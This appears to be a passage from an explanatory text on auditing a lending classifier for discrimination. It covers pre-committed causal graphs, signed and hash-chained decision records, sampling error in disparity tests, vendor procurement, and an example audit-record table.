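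Kareem and Çeliktaş focus on preventing a company from choosing its explanation afterwards. Before deployment, the company publishes a graph that marks each path as allowed or forbidden. In their trial, two experts independently proposed the arrows and labels. They agreed well on which arrows exist (0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and slightly less well on which to allow (0.74). The system then signs a record of every decision, with the inputs, the prediction, each path's contribution and a digital fingerprint of the graph. A chain of fingerprints makes later changes detectable.

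Such a record proves what the company committed to, but the commitment could still be wrong. In the paper's experiment, if the published graph had omitted the direct arrow, every signature would have been valid and the reported harm would have been 0.012. Outsiders need enough detail to repeat the calculation, as the paper itself shows. In one version of its data, applicants over 55 face a penalty, and the paper reports a harm of 0.386 through this "proxy" for gender. But in the printed equations, gender does not influence age, so it is unclear which path from gender carries the harm.

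The record should also include sampling error. Ferrara recommends reporting a statistical test together with the smallest disparity that the sample could detect. With 100 applicants in each group and approval rates near one half, an observed gap must be about 14 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level in a standard test. A test on such a sample can therefore find no significant difference even when there is considerable discrimination.

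Public bodies often buy their systems from a vendor and cannot inspect h. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, recommends making auditability a condition of purchase. It also advises regulators to have organisations justify their choice of measures and benchmarks, instead of prescribing a fixed test. This suits the causal approach, in which the right measure depends on the paths that a particular decision may use. But it also lets an organisation choose a lenient measure, so it works best if the organisation must choose before seeing the results.

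### An audit record for the lending classifier

The example record below is for the lending classifier, with a limit of 0.05 on discrimination, a sample of 1,400 new applications, and the overrides described above.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| System | Fingerprint of h, its inputs, its cut-off and its treatment of missing data |
| Population | New applications in a stated period, with a comparison to people who did not apply |
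| Sample | 700 applicants from each group, none of them used in training or in choosing h |
| Gap in approval rates | 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.35. Stable |
| Direct effect | 0, found by changing the stated group on each application. Stable |
| Effect through income | 0.30 if group influences income, 0 if income influences group. Assumption-sensitive |
| Hidden causes | The total effect stays above the limit unless a × b is at least 0.25 |
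| Justified paths | Whether income is an acceptable ground, with the reasons and the names of those who decided |
| Overrides | 5% of decisions in c+ and 4% in c-, which raise the gap to 0.35 |
| Next audit | After any change to h, the cut-off or interest rates, or when either group's share with a high income moves by 5 points |

The bank should decide on the limit, the measure and the justified paths before it draws the sample, and store them where it cannot alter them. It should also keep each application's inputs, recommendation and final decision, so that another auditor can recalculate the figures with a different graph.
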